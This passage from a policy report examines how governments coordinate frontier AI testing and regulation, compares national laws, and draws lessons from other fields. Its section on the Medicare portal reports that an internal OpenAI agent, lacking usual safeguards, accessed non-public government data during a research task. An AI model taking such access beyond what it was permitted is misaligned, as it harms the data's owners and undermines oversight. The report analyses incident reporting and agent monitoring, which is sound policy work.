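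The American government can also hinder this coordination. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The same month, Anthropic skipped British testing of Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who called this a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute had more overall capacity than the American one.

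Britain regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. When asked how long that access would last, its AI minister said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The EU had a similar experience. Anthropic offered it access to an earlier version of Mythos in June 2026, but an American export directive blocked that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

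Institutes also have reasons to keep the tests themselves private. CAISSI worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful ends. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models learn tests that circulate widely, so the developers of DualChem withheld its data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale has tested about 30 models on the questions. An institute can share the results of such a test much more safely than the questions, but its partners then have to trust a method they cannot fully inspect.

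Other pairs of governments are making their own arrangements. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The two countries will send some sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Six of the Network's ten members are outside that alliance. In November 2026 Britain agreed to share testing practice with Norway, which is not in the Network, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

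### Who is outside

China is the most important country outside the Network. Its developers make some of the leading open-weight models, which members can download and test without permission. UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. But the Network has no Chinese institute with which members can compare methods for testing Chinese models before release. India is also outside the Network, although the Network tested agents in Hindi and planned to meet at India's AI summit in 2026.

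In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes linking the institutes to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers created by a resolution of all 193 member states. Countries outside the Network could then help decide what to measure without joining it, though they would still not see unreleased models.

### Less duplicate testing?

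The Network has probably saved its members some preparation. Several national institutes now use the same software, Inspect, so they don't each have to build their own, and Singapore's team put the multilingual test sets on a public platform. In the Vancouver exercise, members also split the work of translating tasks and reading transcripts.

There is much less evidence that any institute now runs fewer tests. The published summaries of the three exercises don't mention any institute skipping a test because another had already run it. Members deliberately repeated tests to see why their results differed. Agreement on methods could eventually let one institute rely on another's result, but developers' access terms and American policy may still prevent it from getting enough information to do so.

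To measure any reduction in overlap, researchers would need records from before and after November 2024 showing which institute tested each model, what it tested for, and how much time its staff and the developer's staff spent on the work. The American centre, whose work is most likely to overlap with UK AISI's, has decided to stop publishing, which leaves a gap in these records.

Even a clear fall in the number of tests would not prove that coordination had worked, because some of the dropped tests might have caught hazards that the remaining tests missed. The joint exercises compared institutes' scores but did not measure how often the institutes overlooked the same danger. A trial with planted flaws would measure this.

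## How far do international forums and national rules for frontier AI overlap?

The Network compares test methods, but in most other international work on AI, governments make declarations and ask developers for information. A few governments have also passed laws. Developers therefore get similar requests from several forums and have to meet similar legal requirements set by several legislatures.

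### What the forums do

The main forums differ more in who belongs to them than in what they do.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits, held since November 2023 | Governments, developers and others whom the host invites | Declarations and pledges |
| G7 reporting framework, run by the OECD | Developers that volunteer | Answers to a common questionnaire, which the OECD publishes |
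| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 researchers on the panel, all UN member states in the dialogue | Scientific assessments and discussion between governments |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Six governments, ten AI companies and some civil society groups | Commitments on testing, reporting and responsibility |
| US–China channel, announced September 2026 | Two governments | Contact about AI incidents, and a dialogue |
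| Britain's G20 plan for 2027 | Governments willing to join | An agreement on regulation, still to be outlined |

Efforts to govern frontier AI overlap most in their declarations. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on AI. Seven weeks later, six governments signed the Paris call. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing". According to The National, Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026. The next AI summit is in Geneva in June 2027.

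The Paris call is the most detailed of the recent texts. President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that the aim is to "lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption". ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the signatories' commitments. Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating risks, drawing on the Network's work. They will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. They will also strengthen early warnings about serious incidents and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

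Some promises apply only to developers or only to governments. Developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outside experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the call, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. BetaKit reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not. Leaders from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but their governments are not among the six that signed. The list of participants included no EU officials, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, although the EU has the most developed rules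 for frontier models. The signatories plan to build on the Network's work, but only two of its ten members, Canada and France, have signed. The call remains open to others.

The French safety group CeSIA says the Paris Call lacks any means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA's criticism is fair, but it applies to every forum in the table, since they all depend on participants' consent.

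Much of what the Paris signatories promised already happens elsewhere. The Network works on evaluation methods and report formats, and developers describe their safety practices through the OECD's questionnaire. The planned repository would add the results of evaluations, whereas the OECD publishes developers' own accounts of what they do. Whether those results appear will depend on how much the companies decide is too sensitive to publish.

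Other tasks are nobody's responsibility. None of these forums checks whether a developer's public statements are true, and none can make a developer change or withdraw a model. There is also no general arrangement for warning a government when a model built abroad has caused trouble in its country. The US-China channel, which Axios reported in September, covers only those two governments, and the Paris signatories have agreed only to study a mechanism.

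Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have proposed a way to put pressure on developers without waiting for the United States or China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their plan, in which countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil would join EU states in requiring testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets. They would also share a system for reporting incidents. The plan requires governments to agree on common rules, which some may not want. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews.

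### What one developer owes

A large developer with customers around the world already has to follow several sets of rules on frontier AI. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a code of practice published in 2025 explains how developers can comply. In the United States, California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois has SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes these three state laws as "closely related". Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026.

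| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Risk framework | Outside check | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Required | Independent evaluation of the model, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Required and published | None required, but developers disclose their use of outside testers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
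| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Required and published | None required | 72 hours |
| Australia's proposed regime | Announced, with no draft law | Would be required and published | Independent evaluation of the model | "Rapidly", with no period set |

The regimes overlap most on safety frameworks. Under each regime, a developer sets out in writing which severe risks it looks for and how it manages them, so a company could write one document for all of them with a few local additions. The rules mostly require the kind of framework that the leading developers had already adopted voluntarily.

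The column on outside checks covers two different kinds of check. The EU's code and Australia's plan call for someone independent to evaluate the model, while an audit examines whether the company did what its framework promised. An audit can't replace an evaluation, because a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model. A model could also pass its evaluation even though its developer had broken several of its own rules.

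The deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer can meet them all by using the shortest. If a serious cybersecurity breach met every regime's definition of an incident, New York would require a report within 72 hours, the EU within five days and California within 15 days. Reporting to all three within 72 hours would make the first report less complete, and the company would probably have to send updates.

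Differing definitions are a bigger nuisance. In California, for example, a loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Lawyers would have to check the same event against each regime's wording and report it to a different office each time. This is wasteful, but it doesn't make compliance impossible. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example of real conflict, but it comes from outside frontier AI. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it.

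Australia's regime could still change a great deal. The government says that frontier AI companies will have to secure their systems at every stage, manage serious risks, accept independent evaluation, report incidents, publish their frameworks and adapt when standards change. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government has yet to say which companies the regime will cover, what counts as an incident or how large the penalties will be, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In September a minister hoped to introduce bills by the end of the year, but by December they were expected in 2027.

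### The Medicare portal

The Australian plan came out of an incident that the company involved had no clear duty to report. On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent reached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had assigned it to research medical spending. The company later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

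Government emails and text messages released in November show how slowly the news spread. The table uses the Australian dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| What happened | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not know about the incident | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| One agency had the email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

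OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) says the company detected it on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done during training.

OpenAI then emailed its warning to an inbox for public tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The news did not reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute until the ninth day.

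No Australian rule specifically required OpenAI to report what its agent had done. The company can decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. California's law was already in force, but it probably did not cover the case either, because nobody was hurt. Even if it had, OpenAI would have reported to a Californian office, which would be of little use to the Australian government, and the international forums have not filled this gap.

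A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Under a 72-hour rule that started when OpenAI recorded the incident, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A 15-day rule would have saved 14 days. Neither would have affected the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, which were more than half the total. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents, including those they use only internally.

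Better monitoring seems to have worked in a later case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in unexpected ways. As a result, he said, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI had no legal deadline to meet, but an earlier public scandal had given it a strong reason to report quickly.

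The Australian government commissioned a Rapid Review of the Medicare case, led by the prime minister's department, and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. The review recommended considering mandatory, time-limited reports on misaligned behaviour and on cyber incidents involving agents. It also recommended considering changes to the criminal law, including a separate offence of "failure to prevent". According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, the offence would apply to a company whose model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

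A criminal offence could discourage the reporting that the review wanted. A company that discovers an intrusion months later, as OpenAI did, might worry that its report would be used to prosecute it. The review therefore also called for exploring *limited use protections*, which restrict how authorities can use information a company discloses. These might cover near misses and security flaws as well as completed incidents. A parliamentary committee had also recommended extending such protections, but the government's announcement of the new regime did not mention them.

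Prosecutors are not pursuing OpenAI over the Medicare case. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Prime Minister Albanese said the new standards would set out a proper way for companies to notify the government, which should at least address the problem of the unread email.

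### Ways to align the rules

The simplest tool is a *common template*, a single form that several authorities accept. Governments can agree on one without changing their laws much, and each authority can still draw its own conclusions from the answers.

An *equivalence clause* goes further and lets a company satisfy one authority's rule by obeying another's. Under the clause in California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's, and developers may then follow the federal rule instead. The federal government doesn't have to accept anything in return. The clause covers only federal rules, so a report to the EU would not count.

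Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's incident reports and evaluations. Between the EU and Australia, for example, this would save developers the most work, but the model would not get a second check. It would be safer for governments to start with incident reports, since several governments can use the same investigation, and to be more cautious about recognising each other's evaluations.

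Within a federal country, the national legislature can also use *federal pre-emption*, where the national law displaces state laws on the same subject, or a *federal floor*, where the national law sets a minimum and states may keep or pass stricter rules. Neither tool works between countries, because no legislature has authority over the EU, Australia and the United States.

### The FRONTIER Act as a federal floor

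Americans have been arguing for more than a year about whether the federal government should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can displace state law in this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can displace state law, and in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

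The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on larger ones. A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a risk framework, pay for an annual independent audit of its compliance and report critical safety incidents. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also need an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its controls continuously.

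Trahan's summary of the bill lists loss of control as a critical safety incident without saying that anyone has to be injured, so the Medicare case might have qualified. Developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally. But the bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

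Two parts of the July bill would directly reduce duplication. Developers would send incident reports to one federal official, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them too, so a single report could serve many offices. The Commerce Secretary would also be the only federal official able to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could suspend the model's development or use through a provisional order lasting up to 45 days or a renewable final order lasting up to 90 days.

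As introduced, the bill would also have pre-empted some state regulation by barring states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office said this was aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI and protected children.

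Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that changed the clause so that states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal act does, while the act would override weaker ones. It would also require continuous independent assessment for developers that build the most powerful models and have spent at least $5 billion on AI over three years. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that on-site assessors would have access to internal models and staff. Developers would choose their assessors at first, but Commerce would assign them once enough assessors had licences. That change addresses the risk of developers choosing lenient assessors.

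Utah's failed AI bill, HB 286, shows how the July and November versions of the FRONTIER Act differ. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". The July version of the Act would have barred most of these provisions, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) points out, but the November version might allow them.

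The outcome is uncertain because somebody would have to decide whether the Utah law was more protective than the federal one. If a federal act required incident reports within 72 hours and annual audits, but gave whistleblowers no right to sue, Utah's law would be weaker on the deadline and audits but stronger on whistleblowers. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might strike down all of Utah's. If it compared them clause by clause, Utah's right to sue would remain in force, and developers across the country would have to follow the strictest version of each clause that any state had passed.

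The industry fears something close to that second outcome. Schruers argues for one consistent standard in all 50 states and says differing rules hurt small companies most. CCIA's economist has estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about how quickly AI spreads and how productive it makes people. The argument about small companies is also weak for this bill, because its heavier duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion.

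Supporters of state laws worry that AI changes too quickly for a long freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", said Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, of a three-year freeze. Alan Butler of EPIC suggested that Congress find the strongest protections that states have passed and match them in a national law. This is the most promising idea in the dispute, because strict national standards would leave states few reasons to add their own rules and would give developers nearly the uniformity they want. If the standards were weak, most of the present differences between states would remain. The dispute over pre-emption is therefore partly about how strict the federal rules should be.

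At the start of December, Trahan had published only the outline, not the full text. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Until Congress acts, the state laws stay in force. California's already applies, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

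## Which standing bodies coordinate governments in other fields, and have they reduced duplication?

Governments in other fields have tried for decades to avoid repeating one another's work. Chemical regulators agreed in 1981 to accept each other's safety tests, and drug regulators began writing common requirements with the industry in 1990. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 created a board to follow up on banking reforms. Disaster relief has a comparable system, though most of its members are UN agencies and charities. The chemicals system has the most detailed estimate of savings, but it comes from the organisation that runs the system.

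### Accepting each other's chemical tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs a system called *Mutual Acceptance of Data* to prevent duplicate safety tests. A company must test a new pesticide's effects on health and the environment before selling it, which costs about €21.5 million on average. Without such a system, if Europe, North America and Asia each require different test methods, a company selling in all three may have to pay for some tests three times, and laboratories use more animals.

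OECD members agree by consensus on about 150 guidelines that describe how to run each test. Laboratories also follow rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which cover matters such as planning a study and keeping records, and national inspectors check that they do. If a test meets both sets of rules, its data "shall be accepted in other Member countries", according to the 1981 decision quoted by Concawe, a research body of the European oil refining industry. OECD decisions are legally binding on members, so a regulator that refuses valid data breaks an international commitment. The OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* counts 38 members and seven other countries that accept data in this way. OECD staff act as the secretariat.

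The obligation covers only data, and each government draws its own conclusions, so two regulators can read the same study and still disagree about whether to allow a pesticide. Laboratory inspectors can catch many of the mistakes that a repeated test would reveal, but they can't detect a hazard that the guidelines leave out.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* puts the net savings at about €309 million a year, using data from 2016 to 2018. The calculation for pesticides is simple:

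savings = N × C × s × (R − 1)

For pesticides, the OECD used 11 new products a year (N), a testing cost of €21.5 million each (C), 3.5 regions where companies sell each one (R), and 35% as the share of tests that each further region would want repeated if the system did not exist (s). This gives €206.9 million. The OECD treated biocides (products such as disinfectants and preservatives) and industrial chemicals in much the same way.

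| Saving or cost | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Pesticide tests not repeated | 206.9 |
| Biocide tests not repeated | 61.3 |
| Tests on new industrial chemicals not repeated, or replaced by computer predictions | 44.7 |
| The same for existing industrial chemicals | 0.8 |
| Shared formats for companies' applications and governments' reviews | 4.2 |
| Secretariat and meetings | −8.4 |
| Net saving | 309.5 |

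Eleven pesticides a year therefore account for about two-thirds of the total. The weakest number in the calculation is s, which is based on companies' estimates of how much of their data other regulators would reject if each region had developed its own methods. The OECD considers these estimates conservative, because regulators would probably reject more than a third of data produced by unfamiliar methods. But the companies also benefit from the system, and the calculated savings are proportional to s. If regulators would have wanted only 10% of tests repeated, the pesticide saving would be €59 million.

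Even so, the system almost certainly saves more than it costs to run. Savings on pesticide tests alone would cover the €8.4 million annual cost if regulators would otherwise have required just 1.4% of those tests to be repeated.

The estimate leaves out the savings when regulators periodically review older pesticides, and the one-off savings for companies as South Korea and Turkey adopted chemicals laws similar to the EU's. It also assigns no monetary value to sparing the roughly 32,700 animals a year that laboratories no longer use to test new industrial chemicals. Its costs include the secretariat and delegates' travel and time, but not what governments spend on inspecting laboratories or the cost of any hazard that a repeated test would have caught.

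Earlier OECD reports estimated savings of €90 million a year in 1998 and €177 million in 2010, after adjusting for inflation. Nearly half of the increase since 2010 comes from biocides, which the 2010 report did not count.

### Agreeing on what drug companies must show

A duplicate drug trial costs money and exposes more patients to an experimental treatment. Regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990 to agree on common technical requirements for medicines. It has had its own secretariat and legal status as a Swiss non-profit since 2015, and other regulators have joined, including China's. In an anniversary publication, ICH (2021) lists preventing unnecessary duplication of clinical trials among its aims.

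A working group of experts first agrees on a draft ICH guideline by consensus. The ICH's assembly sends the draft to regulators, who consult the public in their own countries. After revisions, the ICH recommends a final text, and each regulator adopts it under its own procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, issues the guidelines as guidance to companies, according to its edition of ICH's *Good Clinical Practice (GCP) E6(R3)* (2023). That guideline, on how to run trials, went out for consultation in May 2023, and the ICH announced its adoption 20 months later, in January 2025. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026) is a later version, adopted in June 2026.

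The ICH can't make a regulator accept a trial. GaBI Online's *ICH adopts Good Clinical Practice Guideline for clinical trials* (2025) describes the guideline as a way to "facilitate" mutual acceptance of data, which is much weaker than the "shall be accepted" of the chemicals decision. Most of the pressure on regulators is probably commercial. A company that plans one trial for the whole world will follow the ICH's requirements, and a country that insists on different ones may get new medicines later.

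Regulators sometimes have good reasons to want a local trial, because local patients may differ from those in the first trial in their genes, diet or standard care. A second trial can therefore provide new information, which makes duplication harder to identify in medicine than in laboratory tests of chemicals.

The ICH's common requirements did not end repeated trials. Citeline's *ICH works on harmonizing data acceptance from multi-regional drug trials* reported that conflicting regional demands were still causing unnecessary duplicate trials when the organisation took up multi-regional trials.

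The figures on approval times are more encouraging but harder to interpret. Clarivate's *The shifting regulatory landscape impacts the review of new medicines* summarises a study by the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, which found that approvals in ICH countries became faster between 2007 and 2016. *China accelerates drug approvals, development since joining ICH* (Mak, 2021) reports a similar improvement after China joined in 2017. China was also overhauling its drug regulator in those years, so ICH membership may explain only part of the change. To attribute faster approvals to ICH, researchers would have to compare its members with similar regulators outside it. To measure duplication, they would also need to count trials, because approvals can become faster even if companies run just as many studies.

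The industry's role is the most controversial part of the ICH. Drug companies know which tests are expensive and which rarely find anything, so they can help regulators remove waste. But the associations that helped found the ICH represented companies that develop new drugs. Critics have asked how its requirements affect local manufacturers in poorer countries, research on neglected diseases, and trials that universities run without commercial backing. A standard that lets a multinational company avoid repeating a trial could also make trials too expensive for a university hospital to run.

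The ICH leaves final adoption to public authorities, unlike bodies made up only of companies. That limits the industry's power, but companies still gain an advantage from helping to write the draft. AI institutes face a similar problem because frontier developers know the most about their own models, and a method written without them may be badly designed.

### Checking up on financial reforms

Separate international committees write the standards for banks, insurers and financial markets, and national authorities put them into practice. The G20 founded the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate these bodies and promote financial reforms, as INTOSAI's *WGFMRR Progress report* (2024) explains. The board's members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 and several other financial centres, along with international organisations and the standard-setting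 committees. It has a small secretariat in Basel and decides by consensus, and no treaty gives it power over its members.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) relies on *peer review*, in which members examine how well other members have carried out agreed reforms and publish the findings. Members must accept these reviews to belong to the board. In its handbook, the FSB hopes that the reviews will encourage a "race to the top". A country with poor results risks embarrassment, and investors may take notice, but the board can't fine anyone or change a national law.

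The FSB monitors standards written by other bodies, so it could easily repeat those bodies' own monitoring. Its 2011 framework addresses this by dividing the work according to who is best placed to do it. For example, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has the main responsibility for monitoring Basel III, the rules on how much capital and cash banks must hold. The FSB monitors other reforms itself and brings the results together for the G20. This division of labour is sensible and should spare national authorities some repeated questions. However, the framework only sets out who should do what, so it doesn't show how much duplication it has prevented.

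Recent reviews have concentrated on whether countries carried out the reforms, and have found that they did so only partly. A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* says a 2025 interim report found that "full, timely and consistent implementation" had not been completely achieved despite active monitoring. FindKnowDo's *FSB Chair Calls for Full Implementation of Global Financial Reforms* reports that Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, pointed to the incomplete adoption of Basel III. Countries fell behind on Basel III even though one body was clearly in charge of monitoring it. Clearer responsibilities evidently don't give governments a reason to act when they have domestic reasons to delay.

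The board plans to shift its effort from writing policy to monitoring and helping countries carry it out. Randal Quarles, a former chair, is leading the review, whose next stage will consider why the gaps exist. It would help to know the reasons before adding more of the same monitoring. Countries might also have done even less without peer review, and the implementation record alone cannot rule that out.

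### Dividing up disaster relief

In 2004 Jan Egeland, then the UN's top relief official, commissioned a review of how the world responds to disasters. It found major gaps in aid and poor coordination between the UN, the Red Cross and charities. The next year the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which brings together the main relief organisations, introduced *humanitarian clusters*. Each cluster covers one kind of relief and has a lead agency. The World Health Organization leads on health, for example, and the World Food Programme on logistics.

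The lead agency holds meetings, helps members plan together and should act as the "provider of last resort" if nobody else fills a serious gap. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, provides much of the secretariat support. Members remain independent and mostly decide by agreement, although clusters can influence which projects go into joint funding appeals. Clusters don't enforce standards, and many coordinators felt that policing their partners would damage the partnership.

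*Cluster Approach Evaluation II Synthesis Report* (Steets, Binder and colleagues, 2010) examined clusters in Haiti, Myanmar, Chad, Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Palestinian territories. It concluded that clusters had reduced duplication and made gaps easier to find. According to the full report from Groupe URD (2010), one of the two research groups involved, duplication fell because organisations often learned, at a meeting or from a shared list of who was doing what and where, that they were planning similar projects in the same area.

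The evidence was clearest where a cluster had built a tool specifically to find duplication. Shelter databases in Haiti and the Palestinian territories, and an education database in Uganda, systematically identified duplicate work. They also identified people who had claimed the same help several times and teachers who were not at work.

Clusters brought more attention to subjects that relief organisations had neglected, such as gender-based violence and child protection, but their overall effect on coverage was limited. People receiving aid in several of the countries had noticed little change since clusters began. Only 26% of respondents to the evaluators' survey had ever seen a lead agency act as provider of last resort.

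Organisations kept duplicating *needs assessments*, which they carry out before sending aid to find out what people lack, even though clusters circulated the results. People in Myanmar and Uganda had to answer the same questions for several organisations. An organisation uses its own assessment to raise money and get established in an area, so another organisation's is a poor substitute. AI institutes could have a similar motive to repeat tests if their budgets come to depend on publishing their own results.

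The evaluators found that donors had given more than $57 million for clusters through global appeals, and that coordination cost several million dollars a year in each country. That was less than 1% of humanitarian aid. Relying mostly on interviews and observation, they judged that the benefits "already slightly outweigh" the costs and shortcomings. When planning the study, Steets, Grünewald and colleagues (2009) had warned in *Inception Report Cluster Approach Evaluation Phase 2* that its steering group had chosen only countries with clusters. The team later looked for areas inside those countries where clusters were not active, but conditions varied too much for a fair comparison.

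Clusters have drawn complaints about meetings from the start. In its early *Interim Self Assessment of Implementation of the Cluster Approach in the Field*, the IASC admitted that taking part in a cluster had come to mean attending "often poorly managed" meetings. Some members also suspected lead agencies of using clusters to serve their own programmes and finances. In 2011 the heads of the IASC's organisations agreed to make clusters leaner, temporary and more concerned with results than process, according to the Food Security Cluster's *The Transformative Agenda and the Refocused Clusters*.

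The number of clusters and similar groups still grew, from 1,011 in 2022 to 1,153 in 2023, according to the Humanitarian Advisory Group, partly because organisations wanted coordination closer to the people they were helping. There were not enough staff to run them. By 2024, 61% of coordinators below the national level were also doing another job, according to Humanitarian Action.

Large funding cuts forced a bigger reform in 2025. In *The humanitarian Reset*, Chaiban and Waaijman (2025) called the system "too heavy, bureaucratic, burdensome" and proposed reducing 11 global clusters and four sub-areas to eight clusters. They proposed combining logistics with emergency telecommunications, which already shared a lead agency, but keeping health and nutrition separate because the two need different expertise and a merger could weaken both.

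IASC (2025) records that the heads of the relief organisations broadly agreed that June to simplify clusters. IFRC (2026) announced that the UN's migration agency and the Red Cross federation took joint charge of a merged cluster for shelter, land and camps in February 2026. The Global Protection Cluster has since absorbed its separate groups on child protection, gender-based violence and landmines. The number of relief operations with a UN Humanitarian Coordinator is also falling from 28 to 20, according to WHO's *Humanitarian Programme Cycle implementation package*.

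Having fewer groups should reduce the number of meetings, but it won't necessarily reduce duplication among aid organisations. Chaiban and Waaijman left the analysis of costs and savings until after the decision. The Norwegian Refugee Council, a charity, warns in *What's at stake in the reset* that closing a country's coordination system also makes its crisis less visible and new needs harder to spot. ICVA, a network of charities, points out that clusters often work alongside the UN refugee agency's separate coordination system, which is another source of overlap.

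### Shared methods, obligations and meetings

The systems that ask the most of their members are not the ones with the most meetings.

| System | Common method | Duty to accept another member's results | Pressure on members | Evidence on duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Acceptance of Data | Test guidelines and laboratory rules | Yes, for test data | Legal obligation | OECD's own estimate of savings, based largely on surveys |
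| ICH | Technical guidelines | No | Mostly commercial | Reports of trials still being repeated, and faster approvals with several possible causes |
| FSB | Standards written largely by other bodies | No | Peer review and publicity | A division of roles, with no measured saving |
| Humanitarian clusters | Some shared standards and databases | No | Persuasion and some influence over funding | Evaluators found less duplication but had no control group |

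The table weakly supports the idea that a shared method and a duty to accept results save more than regular meetings do. The support is weak because chemicals, medicines, banks and disasters differ in many other ways. A pesticide test is expensive and easy to define, so avoiding a second one produces a large and visible saving. The value of avoiding a second bank review or needs assessment is harder to calculate.

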